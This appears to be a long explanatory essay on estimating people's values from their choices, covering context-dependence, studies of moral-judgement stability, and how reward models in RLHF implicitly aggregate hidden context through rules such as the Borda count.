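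One reply to Dancy is to specify the reason more precisely. The reason is that I borrowed a book *that you rightfully own*, or that I promised *freely*, and these features may count the same way in every situation. Dancy objects that the list of qualifications could grow until it includes everything about the situation, which would make it useless for deciding anything. But according to the handout, it is hard to think of more than three or four qualifications for any of his examples. Dancy can still say that nothing guarantees the list will end, but a researcher only needs a list that is short enough in practice.

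In *A Computational Framework for Human Values*, Osman and d'Inverno (2024) describe a case where it helped to define a value more specifically. They were working on an app for people to ask one another for everyday help. A community of single mothers took fairness to mean that nobody should ask for more help than they offer. In a later community supporting older people, who mostly needed help and seldom offered any, fairness meant sharing the work evenly among the volunteers. Osman and d'Inverno put both meanings under "fairness" in a branching diagram and give each its own importance. They thus treat what might look like a change in one value's meaning as two more specific values, each relevant in its own setting.

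Some apparent shifts in values disappear when the choices are described better. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, discuss a dinner guest who never takes the largest piece of cake. The guest may refuse a piece at one party and take it at another where there is a larger one. This looks inconsistent if only size matters, but the guest may always want the largest piece that is polite to take. They contrast this with someone who forgets about politeness at the smell of chocolate. There, the context changes which properties the person cares about.

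Describing options more finely can make an account of someone's preferences empty. Dietrich and List show that if "this option in this context" may count as a property, then for any set of choices, some set of preferences will fit, and so explain none of them. They require anyone who claims that a person cares about different things in two contexts to name a difference between the contexts that could be responsible. Berker (2007), in *Particular Reasons*, raises a related objection to particularism. If there is no constancy in how facts give rise to reasons or in how reasons add up to verdicts, it is unclear what it means to call something a reason. A weight that could take any size in any context would have the same problem.

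Another reply is that some reasons hold by default. On this view, pain's being bad needs no further explanation, and only the exceptions do. Defaults are meant to help particularists explain why pain matters more than, say, shoe colour, if either could be a reason in the right setting. *Turning on Default Reasons* argues that all but the most modest versions of the idea are implausible or do not solve this problem. A modest version is still enough for estimation, because a weight that has held in most contexts so far is a sensible first guess for the next one, and evidence from that context can correct it. In *Particularism and Presumptive Reasons*, Cullity defends a middle position on which some considerations can change direction and others always count the same way. If that is right, researchers would need context-dependent estimates for only some values.

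### The price of finer contexts

Distinguishing more contexts leaves fewer observations for each one. Suppose Amber makes 60 choices between an option that serves freedom and one that serves safety. If she chooses freedom about half the time, the margin of error on that share is roughly 13 percentage points. If the choices are divided evenly among 12 contexts, each has only five, and the margin grows to about 44 points. Ten yes-or-no features are enough to define 1,024 contexts. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn that a program given the time of day might assign a person different weights at 9:00 and 9:01. They suggest limiting the number of contexts by clustering similar ones or by using simple rules.

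A researcher could ignore context and use all 60 choices for one estimate, which is called complete pooling, or estimate each context separately, which is no pooling. *Partial pooling* is a compromise between them:

estimate for *c* = *k* × (average in *c*) + (1 − *k*) × (overall average), where *k* = *T* / (*T* + *N*/*n*).

Here *n* is the number of choices observed in the context, *N* is the variance of a single choice due to noise, and *T* is the variance of the person's true averages across contexts. With few observations or very noisy ones, *k* is close to 0 and the estimate stays near the overall average. As observations accumulate, *k* approaches 1 and the estimate depends almost entirely on data from that context.

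Suppose Amber chooses freedom 60 per cent of the time overall but only 20 per cent of the time during outbreaks. Let *N* be 0.25, which is right for choices that could go either way, and *T* be 0.01, which means that her true averages typically differ from the overall one by about 10 percentage points. The estimate for outbreaks then depends on how many choices she has made in them:

| Choices during outbreaks | *k* | Estimated share for freedom |
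|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.17 | 53% |
| 25 | 0.50 | 40% |
| 100 | 0.80 | 28% |

The researcher also has to estimate *T* from how much more the averages differ between contexts than noise alone would produce. One person's answers in a handful of contexts are too few for this, so researchers would usually estimate *T* from many people's answers, assuming that their priorities vary with context to a similar degree.

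Another way to share data is to sort people into groups with the same weights, as in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025). On travel choices, the method's groups partly reflected the purpose of the trip, such as shopping or business. Some apparent differences between people may therefore have been differences between their contexts.

Partial pooling usually reduces the average error across contexts, but it can do badly in a context that is rare and unlike the rest, such as an epidemic. Amber chose safety in four of her five epidemic choices, yet the estimate still has her favouring freedom. A researcher with reason to expect a different ranking in epidemics can pool epidemics separately from quiet years, but Amber's choices alone would be too few to show whether that was right.

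## How stable people's values are

A researcher who pools Amber's choices has to know how much her answers vary by chance and how much with her circumstances. Finding out requires asking the same people the same questions more than once. Researchers have done this at intervals from a few minutes to many years, and the amount of change they find depends less on the interval than one might expect.

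### Minutes to weeks

People's answers to moral questions vary slightly even within half an hour. In *Temporal variability in moral value judgement*, Surdina and Sanborn (2017) had psychology students complete a moral questionnaire about harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity six times in one sitting of 20 to 25 minutes, and analysed the answers of the 66 who passed the attention checks. Students answered by moving a slider, so they could not just repeat a number they remembered. Answers varied notably more between students than within any one student. Average scores changed after the first round and then settled, which is a problem for ordinary surveys because they collect only a first round.

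Imprecise use of the slider does not explain the rest of the variation. In the model that fitted best, a student's answers on harm and fairness rose and fell together, and so did those on loyalty, authority and purity, but the two sets moved independently. Surdina and Sanborn conclude that some of the variation is in the students' moral values themselves. A passing mood could also produce this pattern.

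Small movements of a slider might never change a decision, but two studies of kidney allocation looked at decisions directly. In the larger experiment in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), participants chose which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. They knew how many years of life each patient would gain, how long each had waited, and each one's elderly dependents, obesity and expected working hours. They made 60 choices in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session, in shuffled order. The results come from the 52 of 82 recruits who made at least 300 choices.

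On the three pairs where nearly all participants agreed, participants made their own usual choice at least 99 per cent of the time. On the three pairs that divided them, they departed from their usual choice 12 to 14 per cent of the time. (Boerstler and colleagues put the range for controversial pairs in both experiments at about 10 to 18 per cent.) Only 5 of the 52 participants answered all six pairs the same way every time. These percentages understate how inconsistent people are, because they count only departures from each person's majority choice. Someone who picks the same patient 86 per cent of the time has a 2 × 0.86 × 0.14 = 24 per cent chance of giving different answers on any two occasions.

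Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) used a similar design in *Moral Change or Noise?*, with more people and eight features, including child dependents, past violent crimes and drinking before diagnosis. Sessions were about two days apart. Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions, and they may be more conscientious than the rest. On average, these 404 departed from their usual choice 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair of patients. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient.

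In both studies, answers changed most often on close calls. Boerstler and colleagues estimated each participant's weights and used them to score the patients. On the controversial pairs, participants' choices were less stable when the two patients' scores were closer (a correlation of 0.43 between gap and stability). People averaged 11 to 14 seconds on answers that departed from their usual choice and 9 or 10 seconds on the others, so haste does not seem to explain the changes.

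The Bradley–Terry model predicts that people will sometimes change their answers to hard cases even if their weights never change, so a changed answer need not mean that a person's priorities have changed. These changes still make priorities harder to estimate because, as Boerstler and colleagues point out, hard cases are the most informative about how a person decides. People with very different weights would all give the same answer to an easy case.

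### Changing answers and changing priorities

To test whether the priorities also changed, both research groups fitted a separate statistical model to each session's answers and compared the models' predictions for many new pairs of patients.

In the larger of Boerstler and colleagues' experiments, models of the same person's priorities from sessions on two different days agreed on 80 per cent of pairs on average, only a little more than the 73 per cent for models of two different people. This comparison somewhat understates how much people differ from one another, because the models used to compare different people drew on all of each person's sessions and so contained less noise.

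As a benchmark, the researchers also generated answers from a strict rule that chooses the patient who has waited longer, breaks ties by choosing the one with more elderly dependents, and so on. Models fitted to different sessions of these answers agreed on only 89 per cent of pairs, because 60 answers are too few to recover even a perfectly consistent rule. Boerstler and colleagues take the gap between 80 and 89 per cent as evidence that people change how they decide. But models fitted to someone with fixed weights who wavers over close calls would also agree on less than 89 per cent of pairs. Simulated people with fixed weights and a realistic amount of wavering would have been a better benchmark.

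Keswani and colleagues measure stability in two ways. *Response stability* is the share of a person's answers to a repeated pair that match their usual answer. *Model stability* is the agreement between the models from two sessions, corrected for chance. If two models agree on 80 per cent of pairs and would agree on 50 per cent by chance, their model stability is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. Model stability fell slightly as the time between sessions grew, with a rank correlation of −0.12. Noise that is independent from day to day would not cause such a decline, so this is weak evidence that priorities drift within a week or two.

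The researchers then divided the participants at the median of each measure:

| Answers to repeated pairs | Models across sessions | People | Pattern over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied on fewer features over time |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Did the same, but used more features at the start |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many features throughout, with little change |
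| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used many features and kept changing their importance |

Dividing people at the median makes about half of them "unstable" on each measure, however steady the whole sample is. Keswani and colleagues propose three mechanisms behind the patterns. Some people increasingly rely on the feature they consider most important. Others keep weighing many features in much the same way and waver between answers. The largest group substantially revises how much each feature counts. The evidence for revision is weaker than it looks. The measure adds up the changes from one session to the next, so it can never fall, and its correlation of 0.74 with the number of sessions is partly a result of how it is calculated. People in the largest group also answered faster than those with unstable answers and stable models, so some of them may have been careless.

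Instability makes people harder to predict. When the researchers trained a separate program on each person's choices, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for those who were stable on both. When they trained a single language model, GPT-2, on everyone's choices, the difference was only 5 points, but this model made more errors in every group. The higher error rate alone is not evidence that priorities changed, because someone who chose by tossing a coin would be just as hard to predict. In three of the four tests, the individual programs' errors for people unstable on both measures increased as those people answered more questions after training, which is stronger evidence of change.

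Even so, repeated choices do not show why an answer changed. A participant who relies more and more on the years of life a patient would gain may be tired and making less effort, or may have worked out after a hundred patients what matters most. The recorded choices would be the same in both cases. Keswani and colleagues see this as a fundamental limit of learning from choices and call for data on people's reasons. These studies also do not show how doctors or patients would answer, because the participants were lay people with nothing at stake.

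### Weeks compared with years

If people's moral views drifted steadily, their answers would differ more the longer researchers waited before asking again. Rehren's (2020) thesis, *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, brings together evidence on this. In Rehren's own study, 241 people judged six dilemmas three times, about a week apart. In each dilemma, someone could cause one person's death to save others. For example, a surgeon could kill a patient and give the organs to five people who would otherwise die. Participants rated the act from 1 ("definitely should do it") to 7 ("definitely should not do it").

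Rehren compared the results with those of earlier studies in which people took the Moral Foundations Questionnaire more than once. People answering it say, for instance, whether they agree that it is wrong for rich children to inherit a lot of money while poor children inherit nothing. Surdina and Sanborn based their own questionnaire on this one.

| Questions | Time between answers | Correlation between answers | Answers that crossed the midpoint |
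|---|---|---|---|
| Six dilemmas | 1 week | 0.67 to 0.74 | 12 to 14% |
| Moral questionnaire, 137 people | 30 days | 0.46 to 0.75 | not given |
| Moral questionnaire, 123 students | 37 days | 0.68 to 0.82 | not given |
| Moral questionnaire, 127 people | 1 year | 0.73 to 0.83 | 10 to 15% |
| The same 127 people | 2.5 years | 0.68 to 0.73 | 13 to 20% |

People's answers crossed the midpoint, for example from "should" to "should not", almost as often within a week as within two and a half years. This comparison is rough because the studies asked different questions of different people. Still, most of the change seems to appear within days or weeks and grow little after that, as we would expect if it came from noise and passing influences.

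Asking people a third time better distinguishes lasting changes from noise. If every change lasted, a rise in someone's rating between the first and second week would not predict the next change, and the slope from regressing the second change on the first would be 0. If every change were noise around a fixed opinion, a rise would usually be followed by a fall, and the slope would be −0.5. Rehren found a slope of −0.39 for the dilemmas. If each change is the sum of a lasting step and independent noise, this slope implies that lasting steps account for about a fifth of the variation in the changes.

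Rehren also uses this result to ask whether people had changed their minds for reasons, such as a good counter-argument. Changes made for reasons should last, and most of the observed changes did not. But priorities that depend on context could also change temporarily. If an outbreak began after Amber's first answer and ended before her third, her concern for safety would rise and fall, and three ratings would not be enough to distinguish this from noise.

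### From one activity to the next

Unlike these studies, *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* (Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2019) recorded what was happening in participants' lives when they answered. The researchers asked 374 people, seven times a day for a week, what they had been doing in the past 15 minutes and how important each of nine values from Schwartz's theory had been to them during that activity. The analysis covers 9,416 activities.

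Skimina and colleagues distinguish *value traits*, what matters to a person in general, from *value states*, what matters to them in a particular situation. A person with a strong trait of benevolence is especially sensitive to occasions that call for kindness, but does not always act kindly. In their study, participants' values had a substantially different order of importance during activities than in general. Situations therefore seem to strongly influence which value guides a given act.

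People's priorities may be stable even when the values they report as important change from one activity to the next. A woman assembling a bookcase may report that justice is unimportant to what she is doing, although she cares about it as much as she did the day before. Her answer describes which values the activity involves. To learn whether her priorities vary, a researcher would need to see which of the same two values she gives up each time they conflict, over many occasions. Most everyday activities involve no such conflict. People also choose many of their situations, so differences between situations partly reflect differences between people. Someone who cares about tradition, for example, will spend more time in places where tradition matters.

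### Over the years

A method for telling lasting changes from temporary ones over longer periods comes from Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*. They used the General Social Survey, which between 2006 and 2014 interviewed several groups of American adults three times over four years. Suppose someone's agreement with a statement is 2 in the first interview and 4 in the second. If the person has changed their mind for good, the best guess for the third interview is 4. If they have a settled opinion and their answers vary around it, the best guess is the average, 3. Kiley and Vaisey combine the two possibilities in one equation:

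predicted third answer = α + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer].

Here α is a constant, and β measures how well the earlier answers predict the third. The weight φ is 0.5 if both earlier answers predict the third equally well, which suggests settled opinions. It moves towards 1 if people make lasting changes to their opinions.

Across 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour, settled opinions explained people's answers better than lasting change did. Most of the apparent change was temporary or due to measurement error. Lasting change was somewhat more common among younger people. It was also more common for public behaviour, such as attending church, and for high-profile issues than for private attitudes.

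Measurement error pulls φ towards 0.5, so it can hide some lasting change. If an epidemic moved everyone's answers towards safety by the same amount, α would absorb the shift and φ would not reveal it. A φ of 0.5 also does not mean that people hold firm opinions, because someone who makes up an answer at each interview from the same half-remembered considerations will also keep returning to the same average. Kiley's later dissertation, *Three Papers on Culture, Time, and Attitudes*, examines this separately and tries to establish how common each kind of response is, using 544 questions from ten panels.

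Four years may also be too short to detect lasting change. Lersch (2023), in *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, notes that the claim that such change is rare after the formative years rests on short panels. Lersch adds that the claim conflicts with evidence from longer panels that attitudes and values change after major life transitions. Few people go through such a transition in any four-year period, so researchers using a short panel have few chances to observe the effects.

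The General Social Survey questions mostly concern attitudes and habits, and there is less long-term evidence on values in Schwartz's sense. In *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, Smallenbroek and Stanciu reviewed earlier studies and found that most followed people for three months to three years, often with unrepresentative samples.

Some of these studies suggest that values change a lot. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* cites one in which Australian adults answered a values questionnaire twice, two years apart. The correlation between their two answers was 0.58 for self-direction and only 0.26 for power. Crude measurement may be part of the reason. Even if people's values did not change, the correlation would roughly equal the questionnaire's reliability, which averages 0.57 for the short version of Schwartz's questionnaire. A low correlation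 is therefore weak evidence of change unless the researcher also knows how reliable the questions are.

This problem affects averages less, because noise largely cancels out. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* also analyses two German panels, one lasting 18 years and the other 26. As participants aged, they came on average to value security, conformity, tradition and concern for others more, and power and achievement less. *Longitudinal analysis of the relation between changes in human values* (2025) likewise describes values as fairly stable but gradually changing. It found that changes in values influenced social attitudes, such as views on marriage, more than attitudes influenced values.

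### Age or generation

Older and younger people differ in their values, but this does not show that people's values change as they age. PsyPost's *How your personal values change as you age* reports on a study in which a computer model predicted which of two people was older from their answers to 20 questions about values. It was right 80 per cent of the time when they were at least 20 years apart in age. But the study questioned each person only once, so it cannot separate the effects of ageing from those of growing up in a different era.

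In *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022) followed 1,599 Dutch people for 12 years. Achievement and conformity stayed stable. Among the values that changed, security and self-direction became more important, while power and stimulation became less important. Values changed mainly among millennials (born between 1980 and 1992, according to VU Amsterdam's summary of the research). They changed less among older adults and did not change in the oldest generation.

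Smallenbroek and Stanciu analyzed data from 2008 to 2019 on 10,860 people aged 25 to 70 in the same Dutch panel. They found few differences between people born at different times, and they found that individuals' values kept changing into late adulthood. One possible reason for the disagreement is that leaving out people under 25 and over 70 removes many of those who changed most and least in Leijen and colleagues' sample.

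A deeper reason is that a person's birth year plus their age equals the current year. Suppose a model assigns an effect to each year of age, each year of birth and each calendar year. Adding any amount *k* to the yearly effects of age and birth year, and subtracting *k* from the yearly effect of the calendar, changes the total by *k* × (age + birth year − calendar year), which is zero. Every prediction stays the same, so the data cannot determine *k*, and the researcher has to assume something, for example that the calendar year has no steady effect of its own. In the Dutch panel, the millennials were 16 to 28 at the start, so their changes may be typical of their generation or of young adults at any time. Data on how people born after 1992 change in their twenties would help distinguish the two.

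A society's values can change a great deal even if no adult's values do. Kiley and Vaisey note that over 40 per cent of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage in 1972, but three decades later the view was so rare that the General Social Survey dropped the question. Suppose half of an older generation supports such a law and a tenth of a younger one does. If the older generation shrinks from 80 to 20 per cent of the population, support falls from 42 to 18 per cent without anyone changing their mind. European researchers interviewed in Univers' *Atlas of European Values* think that most change in values occurs between generations, and that most people give virtually the same answers throughout their lives to questions about moral issues such as abortion and euthanasia.

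*Worldwide divergence of values* (Jackson and Medvedev, 2024) compared answers to the World Values Survey from 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. National averages moved apart, most sharply on tolerance and self-expression, and especially between rich Western countries and the rest of the world. Within world regions, however, countries became more alike. Each survey round sampled different people, so the data can't show how much of the divergence comes from adults who changed their values and how much from young people who grew up with different ones.

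## Estimates that leave the context out

Many data sets combine answers that people gave in different circumstances, without recording the circumstances. A researcher can still fit one set of scores to all the answers, and the result looks like any other estimate. But if people answered differently in different circumstances, the fitting procedure is also an aggregation rule that determines how much each circumstance counts, usually without anyone having chosen that rule.

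*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the data used to estimate their values. It can be the month, a passing mistake or the identity of the person answering. It can also be the instructions given to raters, if a company merges ratings of how helpful a chatbot's replies are with ratings of how harmless they are. The paper mainly concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train chatbots. People compare pairs of replies, a program called a reward model learns from the comparisons to score replies, and developers train the chatbot to produce replies that score highly. The reward model normally has no information about who made a comparison, or when.

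### The rule inside the fit

Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the gap between two options' scores determines how often people choose one over the other. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if some context is hidden, the fitted scores rank the options by *Borda count*, a voting rule named after the eighteenth-century Frenchman Jean-Charles de Borda. In their version,

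Borda count of *a* = average over all options *b* of P(*a* over *b*),

where P(*a* over *b*) is how often people choose *a* over *b* across all the hidden contexts together. An option's comparison with itself counts as one half.

The fitted scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In the Bradley–Terry model, this requires each option's predicted average win rate to equal its observed rate. The predicted rate for an option with score *s* is the model's probability that it beats *b*, averaged over all options *b*. This is the same function of *s* for every option, and it increases with *s*, so an option that wins more often on average must have a higher score. This proof assumes that data is unlimited, that every pair is sampled equally often, and that the model can set each option's score freely.

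Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a company whose chatbot advises school students on university admissions. The company asks students what they want to read about, and most are from well-off families and have no use for information on Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80 per cent prefer other content by 1 unit of utility (a number for how good an option is by a person's own standards), and 20 per cent prefer the grant information by 10 units.

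| | Average utility | Borda count |
|---|---|---|
| Grant information | 0.2 × 10 = 2 | (0.5 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.35 |
| Other content | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 | (0.5 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.65 |

Average utility favours the grant information, but the fitted model favours the other content. A comparison records which option a student prefers but not by how much, so the 10 units count no more than the 1. The average may not always be the better guide, because it assumes that a unit means the same for every student. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

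The same thing can happen with one person in two contexts instead of two groups of students. If Amber made 80 per cent of her recorded choices in quiet weeks and 20 per cent during outbreaks, the fit would rank freedom above safety, however much safety mattered to her during outbreaks. If the researcher had collected most of the data during outbreaks, the fit would rank safety first. The weight each context gets depends on when the researcher happened to collect the data.

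Collecting more comparisons of the same kind does not solve the problem. Suppose that in one town, half the residents value closing the bars 3 units more than leaving them open, and the other half value it 1 unit less. In a second town, half value closing them 1 unit more and the other half value it 3 units less. On average, closure is worth 1 unit more than staying open in the first town and 1 unit less in the second, but residents of both towns choose it half the time. Siththaranjan and colleagues use a pair of cases like this to prove that no method can always rank options correctly by average utility from such comparisons.

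The fit still ranks options by average utility if the hidden context only adds noise that is independent across options and has the same distribution for each. Amber's wavering over close calls may be noise of this kind, but an outbreak isn't, because it makes some options better and others worse.

### How the list of options changes the ranking

With two options, the Borda count simply favours the majority's choice. With three or more, it can favour an option that loses to another head to head. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two people prefer red to green and green to blue, and three prefer blue to red and red to green. Counting how many people choose each colour in each comparison gives:

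| | Over red | Over green | Over blue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | – | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Blue | 3 | 3 | – | 6 |
| Green | 0 | – | 2 | 2 |

Red comes first when green is on the list. Without green, blue beats red by 3 to 2, although nobody's opinion of red or blue has changed. In the same way, whoever chooses the items for a survey of values can affect the order of the others by including or leaving out one item.

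The example also shows how people may gain by misreporting their preferences. If two of the three who favour blue pretend to prefer green to red, red's score falls to 5, green's rises to 4, and blue wins with 6. Other voting rules can also reward misreporting. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that it makes a chatbot vulnerable to manipulation by the people who rate its replies.

Developers often clean the data by replacing the divided answers to a comparison with the majority's answer, which can also change the winner. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that the fit then follows a different voting rule, the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many majority contests they win. Blue wins two such contests, red one and green none, so blue comes first.

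Halpern and colleagues trace the equation behind the theorem to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on ranking players in tournaments. They also extend the theorem from uniform sampling to options drawn independently from any distribution. An option's Borda count then becomes its probability of beating an option drawn from that distribution, so the ranking depends on how often each option appears in the comparisons as well as on which options are included.

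Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example in which the fitted ranking depends on how often each reply is sampled. Two equally common types of user compare replies A, B and C, and B has the highest average utility. The fit ranks B above A if C makes up 2 per cent of the sampled replies, but ranks A above B if C makes up 4 per cent, even with unlimited data. This small change is enough to reverse the ranking because A and B are almost tied when compared directly.

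Shirali and colleagues found a similar reversal in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They treated the four answers as options and political groups as types of user. The Borda count ranked the third answer highest, although no group liked it best, while average utility favoured "not at all likely". A moderate change in how often each answer was sampled changed the Borda winner. They selected this question as an illustration and inferred the utilities from a model of choice, so the example doesn't show how common such reversals are.

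Near-duplicates are a related problem for chatbots, which can phrase one answer in many ways. Adding paraphrases of one reply can change the scores of the others. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to replies that closely resemble others in the sample, but someone has to decide what counts as close.

One advantage of Borda count, Halpern and colleagues note, is that it favours broadly acceptable options over ones that a narrow majority supports and others strongly oppose. Critics object that it rewards blandness. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, a third of users strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium ones. The fitted model ranks medium summaries first, although they have the lowest average utility.

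### How large the losses can be

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe the standard method as fitting the utility of a "mythical user" to a varied population, and calculate how badly this can serve the real users. Their measure, *distortion*, is the highest average utility any policy could achieve, divided by the average utility a method achieves in the worst case. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and β measures how closely people's choices follow them. For large β, the distortion of Borda count is at least about β.

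An alternative called a *maximal lottery* roughly halves that figure, to about β/2, and no method can do better if each user makes only one comparison. It selects options at random, with probabilities chosen so that no other lottery beats it by majority preference on average. In the colour example, it always selects blue. When developers also keep a chatbot close to its original behaviour, as they usually do, the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with β, and it has no limit if the two replies in a pair are not chosen independently. These figures are for the worst possible populations, and typical losses may be much smaller.

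Real reward models also depart from the theorem in that they have to score replies nobody has compared, so they cannot set each option's score freely. Halpern and colleagues report a result by Ge and others for models that score an option by a weighted sum of its features. Such a model can rank one option below another even if everyone prefers the first, because the weights that best fit all the comparisons together may get a unanimous one wrong. Researchers also use weighted sums like this to estimate people's priorities from their choices, so their estimates may fit the data well overall and still contradict something everyone agrees on.

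### Estimating a range of scores

As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose *distributional preference learning*, which estimates a range of scores for each option. In one version, each option has a mean score μ and a standard deviation σ, and

P(*a* over *b*) = Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²)),

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. A large σ is a warning that judgements of the option may depend on something missing from the data. For a whole data set, the researchers calculate *r*², the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the options' means. They attribute the rest to hidden context.

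They tested the method on an Anthropic data set of paired chatbot replies, in which people had judged half the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. At first, the standard could be inferred from the prompts, because people had written most prompts in the harmlessness half to provoke bad behaviour. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. With only one standard in the data, *r*² was 0.89 for helpfulness and 0.77 for harmlessness. With both, it fell to 0.53, so the method detected the mixture without being given information about it.

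The researchers then tested scoring models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful reply. They measured how often each model scored the harmful reply above a safe one, and how often it agreed with people about which reply to an ordinary prompt was more helpful. The distributional model in this table assigns probabilities to ten possible scores:

| Scoring model | Training data | Preferred the harmful reply | Agreed on helpfulness |
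|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, by mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, by lowest 1% | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement from 25.1 to 13.4 per cent came from ranking replies by the bottom of their range of scores. Ranking them by their mean scores did worse than the standard model. Ranking by the bottom of the range is itself a cautious rule for combining contexts, because it gives most weight to the standard by which a reply scores badly. This suits jailbreaks, where a harmful reply is worse than an unhelpful one, but elsewhere it may not be what people want.

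The relabelling also made the hidden context unusually strong, and weaker ones may be harder to detect. A wide range of scores doesn't show which context is responsible. The formula treats the scores of two options as varying independently, although an outbreak would raise some and lower others at the same time. Because the method uses the same comparisons as the standard one, it can't recover average utilities in cases like the two towns.

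Collecting different data can help more. With only one comparison from each person, researchers cannot tell an indifferent population from one divided between strong opposing preferences. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per person are enough, under certain assumptions, to recover how different types of preference are distributed. Researchers can also learn more by asking people to pick the best of three options or by recording how long they take to answer. If researchers already suspect that a particular context matters, they can record it and estimate separate weights for each context.

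### Choices that conflict between frames

Economists face the same problem when one person's choices conflict. They traditionally infer what is better for a person from what that person chooses, but this gives no clear answer if the choice depends on which option comes first on a form. The order of the options is an example of a *frame*, a feature that affects the choice but not how good the options are.

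Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose that *x* is better than *y* for a person only if the person never chooses *y* when *x* is available. This criterion never overrules a choice, because it never ranks an option the person picks from a list below another on that list. They prove that every other criterion with this property makes fewer distinctions. They also prove that the criterion's judgements cannot be circular, with *x* better than *y*, *y* better than *z* and *z* better than *x*. That proof requires knowing what the person would choose from every finite set of options.

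The criterion is safe, but it often gives no answer, because a single contrary choice prevents a judgement. In the kidney experiment by Boerstler and colleagues, the criterion could rank every repeated pair for only 5 of the 52 participants. Bernheim and Rangel accept this ambiguity. They describe someone who picks strawberry jam when only one other flavour is on offer, but takes nothing when there are thirty. Taking nothing may be best for this person, or the large display may have overwhelmed them. Their choices alone don't show which, so the criterion treats both options as defensible.

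Whether two choices conflict depends on what counts as a frame. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a condition would change if somebody else made the decision. A car's colour would stay the same, so it is part of the option, whereas the moment at which a person chooses belongs to the act of choosing, so it is a frame. By this test, open bars in an outbreak and open bars in a quiet month are different options, because the danger is the same whoever decides, and Amber's choices about them do not conflict.

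The two ministers' emergency law is a harder case, because people judge the same restrictions differently at different times. If the time of choice is a frame, the criterion favours neither minister. An analyst may exclude some choices, such as those people made while confused or manipulated, and one minister thinks fear has a similar effect. Bernheim and Rangel want analysts to justify such exclusions by objective criteria where possible, but these cannot always be found in the pattern of choices.

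### People who follow the default

Researchers usually observe each person in only one frame, so they cannot tell whose choices would change with the frame. *Revealed-Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2020) shows how to estimate the preferences of people who choose consistently across frames. Suppose an employer randomly gives each new worker one of two pension forms. One form enrols workers unless they opt out, and 90 per cent end up in the pension. The other enrols only those who sign up, and 50 per cent do.

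The 10 per cent who opted out went against the default, so they would presumably stay out with either form. By the same reasoning, the 50 per cent who signed up would enrol with either form. Because the employer assigned the forms at random, these shares apply to the whole workforce. So 60 per cent of workers choose consistently, and 50/60, or 83 per cent, of those prefer enrolment. The other 40 per cent follow the default. In general,

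share of consistent people who prefer enrolment = *Y*₀ / (*Y*₀ + 1 − *Y*₁),

where *Y*₁ is the share who enrol when enrolment is the default, and *Y*₀ is the share who enrol when it is not. If half the workers received each form and a researcher ignored the difference, the pooled data would show 70 per cent enrolling. Goldin and Reck note that pooling frames in this way pulls the result towards 50 per cent, which could change the outcome of a vote that requires a large majority.

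The calculation rests on four assumptions:

1. The default affects what people choose, but not what they prefer.
2. Which default people face is unrelated to how they would choose.
3. People who would choose the same option under both defaults prefer that option. This fails if impatience, for example, leads some workers to refuse a pension that they would be better off with, whichever form they get.
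4. Nobody does the opposite of the default. Workers who did would look like supporters of enrolment on one form and opponents on the other, which would pull the estimate towards one half. The true share among consistent workers would then be at least 83 per cent.

The assumptions do not determine what the other 40 per cent want. The share of the whole workforce that prefers enrolment could be anywhere from 50 per cent, if none of these workers prefer it, to 90 per cent, if all of them do. They may differ from the consistent workers because people who care little about a decision are more likely to leave the form as it is. Some may have no settled preference.

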